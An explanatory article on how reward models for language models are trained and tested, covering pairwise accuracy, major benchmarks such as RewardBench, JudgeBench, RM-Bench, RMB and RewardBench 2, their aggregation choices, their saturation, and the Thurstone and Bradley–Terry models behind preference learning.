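# Measurement models for pairwise preference data in reward model evaluation

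## What a reward model is and how its rankings are tested

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models and to select among their outputs, because having people judge every response would be slow and expensive. Since the scores affect what a language model learns, researchers also test the reward models. In the usual test, a reward model scores two responses to a prompt, and researchers check whether it gives the higher score to the one that the benchmark's makers marked as better. Psychometrics, the statistics of measuring people through tests, has models that turn many right-or-wrong results into a measure of the test-taker. Researchers can apply these models by treating the reward model as the test-taker.

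### Training a language model and choosing among its answers

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first benchmark for reward models, describes the steps. People see a prompt with some responses, usually two, and choose the one they prefer. Each choice becomes a record of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers then copy the language model, give the copy an output layer that produces a single number, and train it until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. This copy is the reward model. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses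 more likely.

A reward model can also improve output without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 16 responses per prompt in *RewardBench 2*. Developers use much the same procedure offline to build training data from the highest-ranked responses. They may not need a reward model where a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code. But many domains offer no such check, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

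Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. A test of rankings is therefore more directly relevant to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning.

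Researchers were late to test reward models directly. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces RLHF from game playing and robotics in 2017 to text summarisation in 2020, and notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, contained no evaluation of its reward model.

### Scalar scores, written verdicts and implicit rewards

A scalar reward model gives a response the same single score every time. The scores have no natural zero or unit, because training on pairs constrains only the difference between two scores. Lambert and colleagues found that few of the reward models they examined had scores centred on zero. A score of 3 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a score of 3 from another.

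A generative judge is a language model instructed to choose between responses or to grade them in text. In the evaluation code of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), for instance, the judge receives both responses in random order and has to name the better one. Skywork, a developer of openly available reward models, publishes sample code for both a scalar model and a generative judge, using the same arithmetic prompt. The scalar model's code retrieves a separate reward for each of two conversations, while the code for the judge, Skywork Critic, picks between responses. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that combine the two approaches by writing a critique and then outputting a number.

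The remaining type needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on chosen and rejected responses, and the trained policy then defines an implicit reward. For a prompt x and a response y, with π the trained policy and π₀ the reference model from which training started,

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here β is a positive constant set before DPO training. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The ranking then depends on which response gained more log-probability relative to the reference model. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −42 under the reference model and −40 under the trained policy, a gain of 2, while the rejected response goes from −34 to −35, a loss of 1. The chosen response ranks higher, even though the trained policy still gives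 the rejected one a higher probability. According to Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), the spread of DPO meant that most aligned models could also be used as reward models.

The choice of reference model can change the score substantially. When Lambert and colleagues left it out and compared the bare probabilities, the average score of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct fell from 82.2 to 64.2, and using a similar but wrong reference model lowered results to about chance level. The test therefore evaluates a pair of models. For a generative judge, it evaluates a language model plus an instruction. Malik and colleagues tried two instructions on each judge, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a rating of each response alone, and reported whichever gave the better result. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name omits part of what was tested.

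### From a triplet to a mark

A triplet is a test item made of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. One of the mathematics items that Malik and colleagues print asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response checks the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. A rejected response claims that 80° is more than 90° and answers "obtuse". (The benchmark supplies three wrong responses to this prompt, which makes it a best-of-four item; keeping one of them gives a triplet.)

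Suppose a scalar reward model gives the acute answer 2.1 and the obtuse answer −0.4. The margin, meaning the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, is 2.5. Because the margin is positive, the ranking matches the answer key, the benchmark's record of which response counts as better, and the reward model gets a 1. Another reward model gives the acute answer 14.0 and the obtuse answer 14.3. Its margin is −0.3, so it gets a 0, even though both its scores are far higher than 2.1. The size of the margin doesn't matter either, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 both get a 1. A generative judge that picks a winner gives no scores, so its pick is compared directly with the answer key.

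These marks for several reward models form a response matrix, a table of reward models by items in which each cell records whether the model's ranking matched the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, describes nearly all AI evaluation as sharing this form. Its matrix for RewardBench has 149 reward models and 2,985 items. The invented example below has four reward models and five items.

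| | 1: good v. poor chat reply | 2: triangle | 3: correct v. buggy code | 4: on-topic v. off-topic reply | 5: helpful reply v. needless refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Reward model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Reward model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Reward model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Share of reward models right | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

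A reward model's accuracy is the average of its row, which is the share of items on which it matches the answer key. Random guessing would yield 50% on triplets and 25% on best-of-four items. The column averages are just as informative, though leaderboards seldom print them. Every reward model gets item 1 right, so that item raises all four accuracies without helping to distinguish between the models.

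### Why accuracy is not yet a measurement

B and C tie at 60%, but they get different items right. Removing item 5 would put B ahead of C by 75% to 50%, while removing item 3 instead would reverse the lead. If the benchmark's makers had written two more items like item 5, with the same results, C would rise to five out of seven (71%) and overtake A, which would drop to 57%, even though the reward models were unchanged.

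On real benchmarks too, the choice between legitimate ways of combining scores can change which model ranks higher. Lambert and colleagues tested reward models on 100 dangerous requests, where the chosen response is a refusal, and on 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the chosen response is an answer. UltraRM-13b, a scalar reward model, scored 18.0% on the dangerous requests and 94.8% on the harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, scored by its implicit reward, got 93.0% and 41.6%. Pooling the 350 items puts UltraRM ahead by 73% to 56%, while averaging the two percentages puts Qwen ahead by 67% to 56%.

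Accuracy also gives each item the same credit, whether every reward model gets it right or almost none does. When benchmarks weight their items, the weights tend to depend on how the items are grouped. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues average six domain scores equally, so each of the 160 items on precise instructions counts about three times as much as each of the 495 items on staying on topic. This weighting affects the overall score, because even the top reward model in their results scored 66.3 on precise instructions and 98.4 on staying on topic. Reward models also score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the items are harder and partly because a random guess is less likely to be right among four responses than between two.

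Psychometric models instead suppose that each test-taker has an unobserved ability and that each item has its own properties, such as difficulty. The marks are evidence about both. A correct ranking on item 1 is weak evidence of A's ability, since even D managed it, and a correct ranking on item 4 is stronger evidence. Ability should stay the same when the benchmark's makers swap items, just as a pupil who scores lower on a harder paper has not become worse at arithmetic. This stability makes the models attractive, but it is an assumption, and the marks may not support it. The difference between UltraRM and Qwen, for example, looks more like opposite leanings on refusal than a difference in ability.

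Gehrmann goes further, arguing that reward models reflect their developers' policies, on refusals for example, and that such models are not comparable with one another. In his view, this puts the value of general-purpose benchmarks in question. The argument is strong for an item like number 5, where two developers may reasonably disagree about which response to reward. It is weak for the triangle item, because the triangle is not obtuse whatever a developer's policy is.

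### Three uses of the same kind of record

Three activities involve data made up of a prompt, two responses and a winner, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one activity to another.

When developers train a reward model, they use each preference record as training data. They adjust the model's parameters so that it tends to give a higher score to the response the labeller chose. At this stage, the responses are being compared with each other, and the reward model is not yet being tested.

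When a site such as Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by votes, the chatbot is the test-taker. Two chatbots answer the same prompt, a person votes, and a statistical model (usually the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward model training) estimates each chatbot's strength from many votes. There is no answer key. Each test item is the prompt together with the opponent, and Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the opponent's strength appears in the model exactly where an item's difficulty would.

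When researchers test a reward model, the model is the test-taker and each item is a whole triplet, including both responses. The answer key specifies in advance which response is the winner. The mark does not depend on which chatbots wrote the responses.

| Activity | Test-taker | Item | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | none | none; each record is training data | labeller's choice |
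| Ranking chatbots by votes | chatbot | prompt and opponent | voter's choice |
| Testing a reward model | reward model | triplet | answer key |

A vote from Chatbot Arena raises the winner's strength on the leaderboard, and a developer can train a reward model on it. The same vote can also be used to test reward models, since Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Malik and colleagues compare with their own, draws its votes from the same site.

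Lambert and colleagues call chatbot comparisons at best an indirect evaluation of the reward model used in training, since a chatbot's success also depends on the model it started from and the rest of its training. Even a system that appears in both a chatbot ranking and a reward model ranking may place differently in each. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, used as generative judges, scored 79.5 and 76.5, behind the 84.1 of a Skywork scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. That reward model could not appear in a chatbot ranking because it writes no answers. Liu and colleagues report that language models that reason better also tend to be better judges, especially in mathematics and code. But this tendency does not determine which of two particular models is the better judge, so reward models have to be compared on the same triplets.

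## How the test items are built

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an openly available reward model, scores 95.1 on RewardBench and 64.2 on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The reward model is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the items. Benchmark makers differ in where they get the wrong responses, how they decide that these are wrong, and how many of them the right response has to beat.

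### Plain pairs: RewardBench and JudgeBench

RewardBench (2024) consists of 2,985 triplets. Lambert and colleagues took most of them from existing test sets and sorted them into four sections.

- Chat (358 items) sets a good reply against a much worse one. In 100 of these items GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, wrote the rejected one.
- Chat Hard (456 items) comes mostly from LLMBar, a set of trick comparisons in which many rejected responses read well but answer a slightly different request.
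- Safety (740 items) pairs refusals with harmful answers to dangerous or offensive requests, and helpful answers with refusals where the request only sounds alarming.
- Reasoning (1,431 items) has 984 coding items, which pair a working program with a buggy one, and 447 mathematics items, which pair a reference solution with a language model's wrong attempt.

The way many of these pairs were built determines which response is better, since a program with a known bug is worse than the working version. People also verified the responses.

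Lambert and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging the share of items ranked correctly within each section and then averaging across sections, so one Chat item counts about four times as much as an average Reasoning item. Within Reasoning, they give mathematics and code equal weight, so each mathematics item counts about 2.2 times as much as a coding item. The 2024 score also included a fifth section of about 17,200 items from older preference datasets. They gave this section half weight, citing noise and the lack of clearly defined tasks.

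In each mathematics item, a person wrote the chosen solution and a language model wrote the rejected one. A reward model that could distinguish human from machine writing might therefore get all 447 items right without checking the mathematics. Items that pair GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca have a similar weakness, because the two models differ in much more than the quality of one answer.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, removed this cue by taking both responses from the same language model. They started with difficult questions that had known answers, drawn from college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked the answers. They dropped every question the model always got right or always got wrong, and built pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the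 rest. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The automatic checker sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its formatting. A judge could have exploited that, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers and discarded any that the two marked differently. This left 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. The published dataset adds 270 pairs made in the same way from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

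JudgeBench shows each pair to a generative judge twice, with the order of the responses swapped. The judge gets the point if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it contradicts itself, it gets nothing. Under this rule, a judge that picks a response at random each time would pass 25% of the pairs, and one that always picks the first response would pass none. A scalar reward model gives the same scores in either order, so its chance level stays at 50%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list a score of 42.0 for the generative judge J1-Llama-8B, which would be below chance for a scalar reward model but is well above the 25% expected from a judge picking at random.

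### Three styles against three styles: RM-Bench

Taking both responses from one model controls for which model wrote them but not for length or layout. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies length and layout on purpose. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong copy replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scalar reward model, gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong copy 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong copy raised its reward to 4.66, above that of the correct response.

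RM-Bench produces wrong responses differently across its four domains. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong answer, using reference answers and unit tests to determine which was which. For safety, GPT-4o wrote the needless refusals under an over-cautious instruction, while an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. Signs of which model wrote a harmful answer can therefore still reveal that it is the wrong response.

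GPT-4o then rewrote every response. Its original answers were detailed and used Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. It removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version and summarised that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, which give nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
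|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Chosen: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Chosen: detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Random guessing would get 50% of the comparisons right. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the incorrect response does in the hard ones, and the styles match in the normal ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style and guessed when the styles matched would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, for an average of 50%. An advantage of the grid is therefore that preferring elaborate style can't by itself raise the overall score above chance.

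Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can have opposite style preferences, which matters when choosing between them. BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct score 64.9 and 64.8 overall, but the first scores 90.7 on easy comparisons and 34.5 on hard ones, while the second scores 57.5 and 69.4.

The styles do not match perfectly either. In chat, the detailed rejected responses average 406 tokens (word pieces) and the detailed chosen ones 351, so a preference for length hurts a reward model even in some "normal" comparisons. The benchmark's size is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's table lists 129 chat prompts but its text gives 183. The table also lists 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts, for a total of 1,327. The overall score weights the four domains equally. The nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six responses, so they are not independent.

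### Lists and large samples: RMB and Preference Proxy Evaluations

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model has to find the best of many responses, so a test with only two may be too easy. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes lists of responses as well as pairs. Its roughly 3,200 prompts come from real users, mainly from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They cover 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models of very different strength wrote the responses.

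The answer key comes from GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, it listed five features that a good response should have, then graded every response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different grades, left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more as too easy, and ended up with over 18,000 pairs. To check the key, three annotators compared 200 sampled pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation in taste, but the key also reflects one model's preferences. This may partly explain why GPT-4o, from the same developer, tops the RMB leaderboard.

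A list in RMB consists of a prompt, one winner and at least two losers. The reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. Random scores would pass a third of the time with two losers and a fifth of the time with four, so the chance level depends on the number of losers. A judge that compared the winner with each of two losers separately, tossing a coin each time, would pass a quarter of the time. The lists are much harder than the pairs. GPT-4o scores 81.5% on the helpfulness pairs and 63.9% on the helpfulness lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro falls from 66.1% on the harmlessness pairs to 29.9% on the harmlessness lists. A model's overall score is the plain average of its four scores on pairs and lists for helpfulness and harmlessness.

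*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts with different kinds of answer key. The human part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and uses users' votes as the key. The votes come from 6,120 people and the responses from 20 language models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English. The accuracy calculation excludes votes for a tie. Each pair records which two models competed, so Frick and colleagues can also rank the 20 models by the reward model's choices and compare that ranking with the one from human votes.

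The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. The prompts come from five established tests with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models produced all 32 responses. Frick and colleagues discarded prompts on which the model was always right or always wrong. With some exceptions, they also discarded prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right.

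With so many responses they can simulate best-of-N sampling directly. They draw K of the 32 responses at random, let the reward model pick its favourite, and check whether the pick is right. Averaged over many draws, this gives

score(K) = E[ g(the response in the draw with the highest reward) ],

where g is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Take a prompt for which 8 of the 32 responses are right. A reward model that scores at random picks a right one 25% of the time whatever K is. A perfect reward model succeeds whenever the draw contains a right response at all, which happens in 25% of draws at K = 1, 44% at K = 2, 70% at K = 4 and 100% at K = 32. Real reward models usually fall in between. Sometimes the curve turns down as K grows, because a larger draw is more likely to contain a wrong response that the reward model overrates.

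Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to its highest point, its end point at K = 32 and its average squared distance from the perfect result. They also rescale the scores within each prompt and measure how well they separate right from wrong responses. Because a generative judge cannot easily compare 32 responses at once, they draw five pairs of one right and one wrong response from each prompt and measure ordinary pairwise accuracy, for which chance is 50%. The best reward model in their 2024 results, Athene-RM-70B, reached 69% on these pairs.

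### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues combined several of these ideas in RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Five domains use best-of-four items, and the sixth, Ties, has its own rule.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Check on the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | chatbot users | factual errors, some of them made on instruction | agreement of two language models |
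| Precise instruction following | 160 | chatbot users, with an added constraint | they break the constraint | a program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | chatbot users | wrong answer | majority vote of model answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing set on refusals | they comply with a request they should decline | written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | chatbot users | they answer an altered prompt | people checked the method, not every item |
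| Ties | 102 | the benchmark's makers | wrong answer | people |

In one item from Focus, a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response gives arguments on both sides. To get the rejected responses, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompt slightly and collected answers to the new versions. These rejected responses, which might answer other questions well, include one on the bombings' effects on international relations and another on their environmental impact.

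Items for precise instruction following test whether a response obeys a constraint, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. If a weak language model obeyed the constraint and a strong one ignored it, people could reasonably disagree about which response is better. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that the responses differ mainly in whether they obey the constraint. They also removed some constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

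A judge normally gets one point or none on a best-of-four item. But some generative judges grade each response separately and can give several the same top grade. If the right response is among those tied for first, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie.

The Ties domain covers prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should put every right answer above every wrong one without having strong favourites among the right ones. The score has two parts. The first is accuracy, which requires all right answers to outscore all wrong ones. The second compares two gaps: the margin between right and wrong answers has to exceed the spread among the right answers. If the margin runs from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one, the two conditions are

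lowest right > highest wrong,

lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and the wrong answers brown and pink at 3.1 and 2.0. It meets the first condition because the lowest correct score, 4.2, is higher than the highest wrong score, 3.1. It meets the second because the margin between those two scores, 1.1, is larger than the spread among the correct answers, 0.8. If red scored 9.0 instead, the model would still meet the first condition but fail the second, since the spread would be 4.8. In reinforcement learning, such a reward model would push the policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering "brown".

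Malik and colleagues combine the two parts in a weighted score but do not state the weights. The chance level depends on how many answers an item has. With three right and two wrong answers, random scores would meet the first condition one time in ten. Unlike the other domains, Ties uses the size of the reward differences and not just their sign. Rewards have no natural unit, but the two gaps can be compared because they come from the same reward model, so doubling all its scores or adding 10 to each would change neither result.

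### What each design choice buys and costs

The item formats and sizes compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Item | Number | Answer key | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | pair | 2,985 | construction, checked by people | 50% |
| JudgeBench | pair, shown in both orders | 350 + 270 | automatic correctness checks | 50% for scalar models, 25% for a coin-tossing judge |
| RM-Bench | nine comparisons per prompt | 1,327 prompts | automatic checks or annotators | 50% |
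| RMB | pairs, and winner against two or more losers | over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4 grades | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | pair | 16,038 | users' votes | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness part | 32 responses per prompt | 2,555 prompts | automatic correctness checks | share of right responses; 50% for pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | best-of-four; several right answers in Ties | 1,763 + 102 | varies by domain | 25%; varies in Ties |

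Prompts reused from an existing test often come with reference answers or unit tests, which make the answer key easy to produce. But they risk contamination, because the language model underlying the reward model may have seen them in training. Reuse also builds in some agreement when researchers compare a reward model benchmark with language models' results on other tests that use the same prompts. Malik and colleagues make this criticism of the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. About 70% of the prompts in their own benchmark are unreleased questions from real users, and they checked all of their prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. This took a lot of work, and further filtering and manual checks reduced the set from around 3,000 prompts to 1,865. Prompts also stop being unseen once the benchmark is public. Frick and colleagues can replace the human preference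 part of Preference Proxy Evaluations with new votes from Chatbot Arena, which is probably the easiest remedy available.

The errors in rejected responses can be natural or deliberately planted. A benchmark maker who plants an error knows where it is and can produce as many items as needed. Frick and colleagues object that planted errors differ from those a reward model encounters in use, and some evidence supports this. When Malik and colleagues built versions of their Factuality domain with different kinds of rejected responses, natural errors were harder for reward models to detect than errors a language model had been instructed to make. They still used a mixture because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items.

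When one language model writes both responses, their style reveals less about which is better. But JudgeBench selects questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable, so they may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, which is a reason to use responses from many models. RewardBench 2 uses 20. The two approaches conflict, and only the Precise instruction following domain gets some of the benefit of both, with one model per prompt and five across the domain. The choice may matter little for some kinds of item, though. When Malik and colleagues built Factuality items both ways, they found no clear difference in difficulty, and the scores had correlations above 0.85.

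**Human preference or verifiable correctness.** Human votes can cover any prompt, including requests for poems or advice where no program could check the answer. They also vary from person to person, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. In Frick and colleagues' 2024 results, even a group of language models voting together matched only 68.6% of the human choices. Correctness gives a more reliable answer key, though both kinds of key contain mistakes. Tan and colleagues justify using correctness by arguing that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then please by its style. If a prompt asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", because the true statement ignores the question. This ordering is reasonable for exam questions but less obviously right for everyday chat, where a small factual slip may matter less to the user than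 an unreadable answer.

RewardBench 2 weights its domains equally, which affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 overall, ahead of the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts reverses the order, with QRM-Gemma at 83.0 and Gemini at 80.4. QRM-Gemma gains because it does well on Focus and Safety, which contain half the prompts, and badly on precise instructions, which make up under a tenth. Averaging over items gives more weight to domains with more prompts, whether or not they are more important. Averaging over domains avoids this, but it makes the overall score depend heavily on small domains.

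### How the benchmarks have aged

RewardBench became much less useful within about a year. The best open reward model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0. By mid-2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues listed several above 93, and Stanford AIMS Lab now marks RewardBench in its measurement database as saturated, meaning scores have little room left to rise.

The more serious problem is that gains at the top of RewardBench stopped carrying over to other tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 could come with better, worse or unchanged results on newer benchmarks. For example, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 93.7, but the Skywork model scores higher in all six other columns of their results table, by about 10 points on average. Developers may have tuned their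 models to RewardBench, knowingly or not. Of the top 20 models on it, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues also suspected that developers had fitted their models to RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.97 across 17 reward models the team had trained, but agreed less well for models from other developers. The team had made some of its 17 models deliberately bad by training them on preferences with the labels reversed. Such a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation, so the contrast fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

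The lower chance level explains little of the drop of about 20 points on RewardBench 2. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, falls from 95.1 to 76.5. For a rough estimate, we can assume that a reward model either identifies the correct response or picks at random. To score 95.1% on pairs, it would have to identify the correct response without guessing on 90.2% of items, and it would then score about 92.7% on equally difficult best-of-four items. The lower chance level therefore accounts for only two or three of the 18.6 points. The rest comes from harder material and the extra chances for error with three rejected responses.

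The highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' results is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from July 2025. Scores on Safety (96.7 for this model) and Focus were already close to their limit by then. Language models have improved considerably since, so 84.1 is best taken as a lower bound on what reward models could do in late 2026. Newer papers do not always test the newest competitors. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of September, took its comparison scores from Liu, Zeng and colleagues where possible. It used RewardBench 2, Preference Proxy Evaluations, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but not the original RewardBench. The Stanford database marks RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench as not saturated.

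Anyone who wants to fit a measurement model to these benchmarks should check which version of the data they have, because the counts differ:

| Benchmark | Items in the paper | Items in Stanford's database | Reward models in Stanford's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 2,733 | 118 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 1,824 | 188 |
| JudgeBench | 350 (GPT-4o pairs) | 350 | 19 |

The database omits 252 items from RewardBench and 41 from RewardBench 2 without explanation. The response matrix in the lab's textbook chapter is another version, with all 2,985 RewardBench items. The database versions also contain some scores between 0 and 1, which record ties. These make up under 1% of the cells for RewardBench and about 2% for RewardBench 2. A model for right-or-wrong data cannot handle fractional scores, so an analyst has to round them, drop them or choose a model that allows partial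 credit.

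## How two scores become a probability of ranking correctly

A scalar reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it ranks any one triplet either correctly or incorrectly. Its probability of ranking correctly is the fraction it would get right across many triplets of the same kind. Psychologists and statisticians worked out the mathematics decades ago for people comparing two things at a time, such as weights or samples of handwriting, and developers later adopted it for training reward models.

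### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

People who compare the same two weights repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next. The impressions follow a normal distribution. Its centre is the object's scale value S, and its standard deviation σ is the object's "discriminal dispersion". On each occasion the person picks the object that makes the stronger impression. If r is the correlation between the deviations of the two impressions from their centres, the probability of picking object 1 is

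P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Thurstone used the law in the other direction, to get a distance from an observed proportion of choices. He described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The last, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the dispersions equal. With that common dispersion as the unit,

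S₁ − S₂ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(proportion of choices for object 1).

An object that wins 76% of comparisons with a rival is therefore one unit above it. The √2 is there because both impressions vary, so their difference varies more than either one alone.

Equal dispersion is a substantial assumption. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as impressions of B. People pick B over A 71% of the time and C over B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times as wide as the gap between A and B. Thurstone also warned that a normal distribution may not fit a group of judges that some prejudice has split into camps.

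### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Researchers have since applied paired comparisons mainly in food technology, marketing and sport, according to Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*. Each object has a positive strength π, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(1 over 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂).

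An object of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Agresti (1992) gives the equivalent form in which the log-odds of winning equal a difference between two parameters. With r for the logarithm of π, this becomes

P(1 over 2) = logistic(r₁ − r₂), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic curve is very close to Thurstone's normal curve. Φ(z) and logistic(1.7z) never differ by more than about one percentage point, so pairwise data can rarely show which curve is correct.

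To train a reward model, developers replace the log-strengths with the rewards it gives to the chosen and rejected responses. They then adjust its parameters to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = −(1/n) Σ log logistic( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where the sum runs over n preference records and x is the prompt. In the triangle example from the first section, one reward model had a margin of 2.5. If that triplet were a training record, the model would be giving the labeller's choice a probability of 92%, for a loss of 0.08. The reward model with a margin of −0.3 would be giving it 43%, for a loss of 0.85. The loss keeps falling as a positive margin grows, so training takes account of the margin's size even though the usual test does not.

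### What theory justifies and what it assumes

The Bradley–Terry model suits a chatbot ranking because each chatbot takes part in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite Chatbot Arena data with 130 models and over 1.7 million votes, which is more than 26,000 comparisons per model on average. A response in a training set usually appears in just one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate strength for each response takes on the order of N log N comparisons.

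Reward models compute a response's strength from features of its text, so they can score responses that nobody has compared. The idea goes back to 1973, when A. Springall made log-strength a weighted sum of measured features, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* explains. Modern reward models use a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

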